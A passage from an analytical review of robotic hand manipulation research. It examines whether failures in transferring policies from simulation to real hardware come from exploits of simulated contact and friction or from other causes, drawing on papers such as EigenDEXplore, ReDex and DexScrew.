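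Wang and colleagues argue that the physics gap remains large even without vision and touch. A policy that uses only joint angles avoids errors from cameras and touch sensors, but "physics" here includes friction, motors and delay as well as the contact solver. The team had tuned the motor gains by comparing simulated and real finger movements with the hand empty, which makes a motor error less likely, but the paper doesn't report how much error remained. No experiment changed the contact settings, so none isolated the effect of simulated contact.

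The 24 per cent success rate may not measure a gap between simulated and real physics. That policy had to spin a pen without visual or tactile input, which the earlier joint-angle policy had failed to do in simulation. The paper doesn't give the policy's success rate in simulation, which one would need to separate poor imitation from poor transfer.

The replays are evidence against a large role for false contact. Fixed commands from the simulator turned the objects at least halfway in almost half the trials on a real hand, whose fingers can't overlap anything. The replayed runs were a selected sample, though, and other behaviour transferred less well. Without a reward for keeping the pen level, policies learned to spin it at a tilt, which worked in simulation but hardly ever in replay. The tilted pen might have slipped on the real hand because friction was lower there, or overlap might have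 held it up in simulation. The team solved the problem by changing the reward, which didn't require knowing the cause.

Fine-tuning can also teach a policy to cope with the real hand without showing whether friction, motors or delays caused the failures, because the 45 recordings reflect all three at once.

### Is a slippery pinch an exploit?

*EigenDEXplore* describes a grasp that looks more like an exploit of simulated friction. The team trained two policies to use tools with a robot arm and a 22-joint hand. One explored by varying each joint independently, while the other also tried coordinated movements derived from recordings of human hands. They ran ten trials on the real robot for each combination of tool and path, across hammering, wiping, scooping and brushing. The first policy completed 33 per cent of the path on average, and the second 82 per cent.

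The first policy usually held the tool in an awkward pinch, with the middle finger's pad on one side and the backs of its two neighbours, the index and ring fingers, on the other. The backs of the real fingers have little friction, so the tool tended to slip. The second policy held tools between the pads of the thumb, index and middle fingers, more like a person would.

If the backs of the fingers had as much friction as the pads in simulation, the pinch could have held more weight in training than it can in reality. Suppose each side presses with 2 newtons and every simulated surface has a friction coefficient of 1. Ignoring any twisting, friction can then support 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 newtons. If the backs have a coefficient of 0.3 on the real hand, friction can support only 2 × (1 + 0.3) = 2.6 newtons. A 300-gram tool weighs 2.9 newtons, so it would stay in the simulated hand but slip out of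 the real one.

Under the definition used here, this would be a contact exploit if correcting the friction on the backs lowered the policy's reward. The policy would then be exploiting a wrong friction setting, not overlap or a solver error. One could check by measuring the friction of the real pads and backs, putting those values into the simulator and rerunning the frozen policy. *EigenDEXplore* reports no such test.

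A simpler explanation is that the policy with the pinch may have found a clumsy grasp and never improved on it. By the end of training, it reached only 4.9 targets in a row in simulation, compared with 14.1 for the other policy. If the pinch had exploited unrealistic friction, it should have done well in simulation and badly on hardware, but it did badly in both. The team's explanation is that varying joints independently makes coordinated grasps hard to discover.

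The second policy trained in the same simulator and learned a better grasp, so any friction error in the simulator didn't force a policy to use the backs of the fingers. The team had also let the fingers spread through their full sideways range, which an earlier version of the task had restricted, and this may have made it easier to trap a tool between neighbouring fingers. The comparison uses one trained policy per method, so another seed might not have learned the pinch.

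In the same paper, simulation predicted hardware results quite well on *DeXtreme*'s cube task. The two exploration methods averaged 8.8 and 12.3 targets in simulation. On a real Allegro Hand, they averaged 8.45 and 11.90 over 40 trials each. The match is partly luck, because the simulated figures average five seeds and include randomized conditions, while the hardware figures come from one policy per method. Printed markers also made the cube easier to locate. Still, these policies seem unlikely to have relied heavily on false contact.

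### What does correcting a finger by hand reveal?

*ReDex* repairs failing policies by letting a person move individual fingers. When a finger goes wrong, the operator selects it with a keyboard, its joints become soft, and the operator pushes it where it should go. The simulation-trained policy keeps controlling the other fingers. Fingertip sensors record the forces, and a new policy learns from the corrected runs, 30 for each object to be flipped and 10 for each screwdriver.

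| Task | Original policy | Corrected policy | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a cuboid | 4 successes | 20 successes | 25 |
| Flipping a phone | 3 successes | 23 successes | 25 |
| Turning a normal screwdriver | 26% of a full turn | 95% | 25 |
| Turning a small screwdriver | 33% | 99% | 25 |
| Turning a large screwdriver | 19% | 92% | 25 |

Overall, the flipping success rate rose from 14 to 86 per cent over 50 trials per policy, and average screwdriver progress rose from 26.0 to 95.3 per cent over 75 trials per policy. These gains are far too large to be explained by chance variation between trials.

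The failures happened at the contacts. During flipping, the hand released the object at the wrong moment. During screwdriver turning, it put a finger in the wrong place or pressed too weakly. But a contact can fail on hardware even if the simulator computes contact perfectly. A thumb may let go late because its motor lags, because the surface grips more than expected or because the policy never learned the right timing. Pulling the thumb back helps in all three cases, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

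The amount of correction is more informative. For the cuboid, the operator only had to draw the thumb back slightly, for 24 per cent of the recorded time, and the rest of the hand worked as it had in simulation. If the whole flip had depended on overlap, correcting the thumb probably wouldn't have been enough. The argument is weaker for the screwdrivers, because the operator guided at least one finger for 39 to 84 per cent of the time.

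The corrected policies also had more information, since they observed fingertip forces as well as the joint angles available to the original policy. The team compared partial and complete versions of its method on the cuboid, with 10 trials each. Copying the corrected movements alone succeeded in 4 trials, adding force observations raised this to 6, and the complete method succeeded in 9. Even the gap between 4 and 9 could arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so these trials can't show how much each part contributes.

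Real contact data wasn't enough by itself either. Two other methods trained on the same corrected runs, with the same force readings, but learned only adjustments to the original policy's commands. One flipped the cuboid in 3 of 25 trials and the other in 1 of 25.

### What if the simulator is wrong on purpose?

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) presents DexScrew, a system that trains a hand to tighten nuts and turn screwdrivers without relying on an accurate simulator. In simulation, the nut or handle turns on a hinge fixed to a base, with no screw thread, and the policy learns only how the fingers should move.

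The team collects touch data on the real robot instead of simulating it. An operator steers the arm while the simulation-trained policy moves the fingers, and sensors record contact at the fingertips. The team then trains a new policy to control both the arm and the fingers, using 50 of these recordings for each of two nut shapes and 72 for the screwdriver.

In ten screwdriver trials, the policy transferred directly from simulation completed an average of 41.6 per cent of the required rotations and never completed them all. The new policy, with touch and a short memory, averaged 95.0 per cent over ten trials. A version without touch or memory averaged 69.2 per cent, so learning from real recordings seems to have helped on its own.

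The direct policy's failures have an obvious explanation other than overlap. The simulated handle was on a fixed hinge and couldn't tip over, but a real screwdriver can tilt and slip. The new policy could also move the wrist to straighten the tool, while the direct policy apparently controlled only the fingers. The comparison therefore shows that DexScrew's approach works, but not how much of the improvement comes from better contact.

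The team made the simulated nut unusually thick so that the policy wouldn't learn to push hard on it from below. The hinge would hold the nut in place however hard the fingers pushed, so this strategy could earn reward in simulation and fail on a real nut. It wouldn't be a contact exploit in the sense used here, because the flaw would lie in the hinge and the simulator could still compute the contact between finger and nut correctly.

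### Large differences with the same contact physics

*Closing the Reality Gap* shows how much hardware performance can change for reasons other than the contact model. Zhao and colleagues trained several policies to turn a cube in 90-degree steps about one axis, varying what each policy could observe. They tested each policy ten times on a real five-fingered hand and counted consecutive successful turns.

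| What the policy observes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Contact location, contact force and cube orientation | 25.1 | 22 |
| The same, but with orientation in a different format | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| No contact force | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| No cube orientation | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| No touch information | 1.1 | 1 |

The paper lists only nine results for the last row. Runs varied widely, and the best policy's ten runs ranged from 8 to 55 turns.

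The second row shows why contact should not be blamed too quickly. Its policy received the cube's orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, instead of the six numbers that the best policy used. Two different quaternions describe the same orientation, which can cause problems for a neural network. Changing the format cut the mean number of turns from 25.1 to 2.9. Someone who saw only the second policy drop the cube after three turns might well have suspected the contact physics.

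The paper gives no matching scores in simulation, so the weaker policies may have done badly there too. In that case, the table would show differences in how well the policies learned the task rather than in how well they transferred to hardware.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that touch is indispensable for this kind of task. It clearly mattered on their robot, but Dactyl's policy turned a block many times without any touch signal. Unlike Dactyl's policy, which observed the block's position, Zhao's policy doesn't receive the cube's position. Contact locations may have been its best information about where the cube was, so touch could have helped by making up for the missing pose information.

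In the longer version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues also make the most direct claim about exploits. They warn that policies trained to pick objects up from a table often exploit unrealistic friction, producing precarious two-finger pinches that fail on a real hand. To avoid this, they trained their grasping policy to catch falling objects, which encourages it to wrap all its fingers around them. They don't report how often the bad pinches appeared, how the simulated friction compared with the real value, or how a policy trained at a table performed on the same robot. The warning is useful because it comes from people who train such policies, but it doesn't establish how often simulated contact is to blame.
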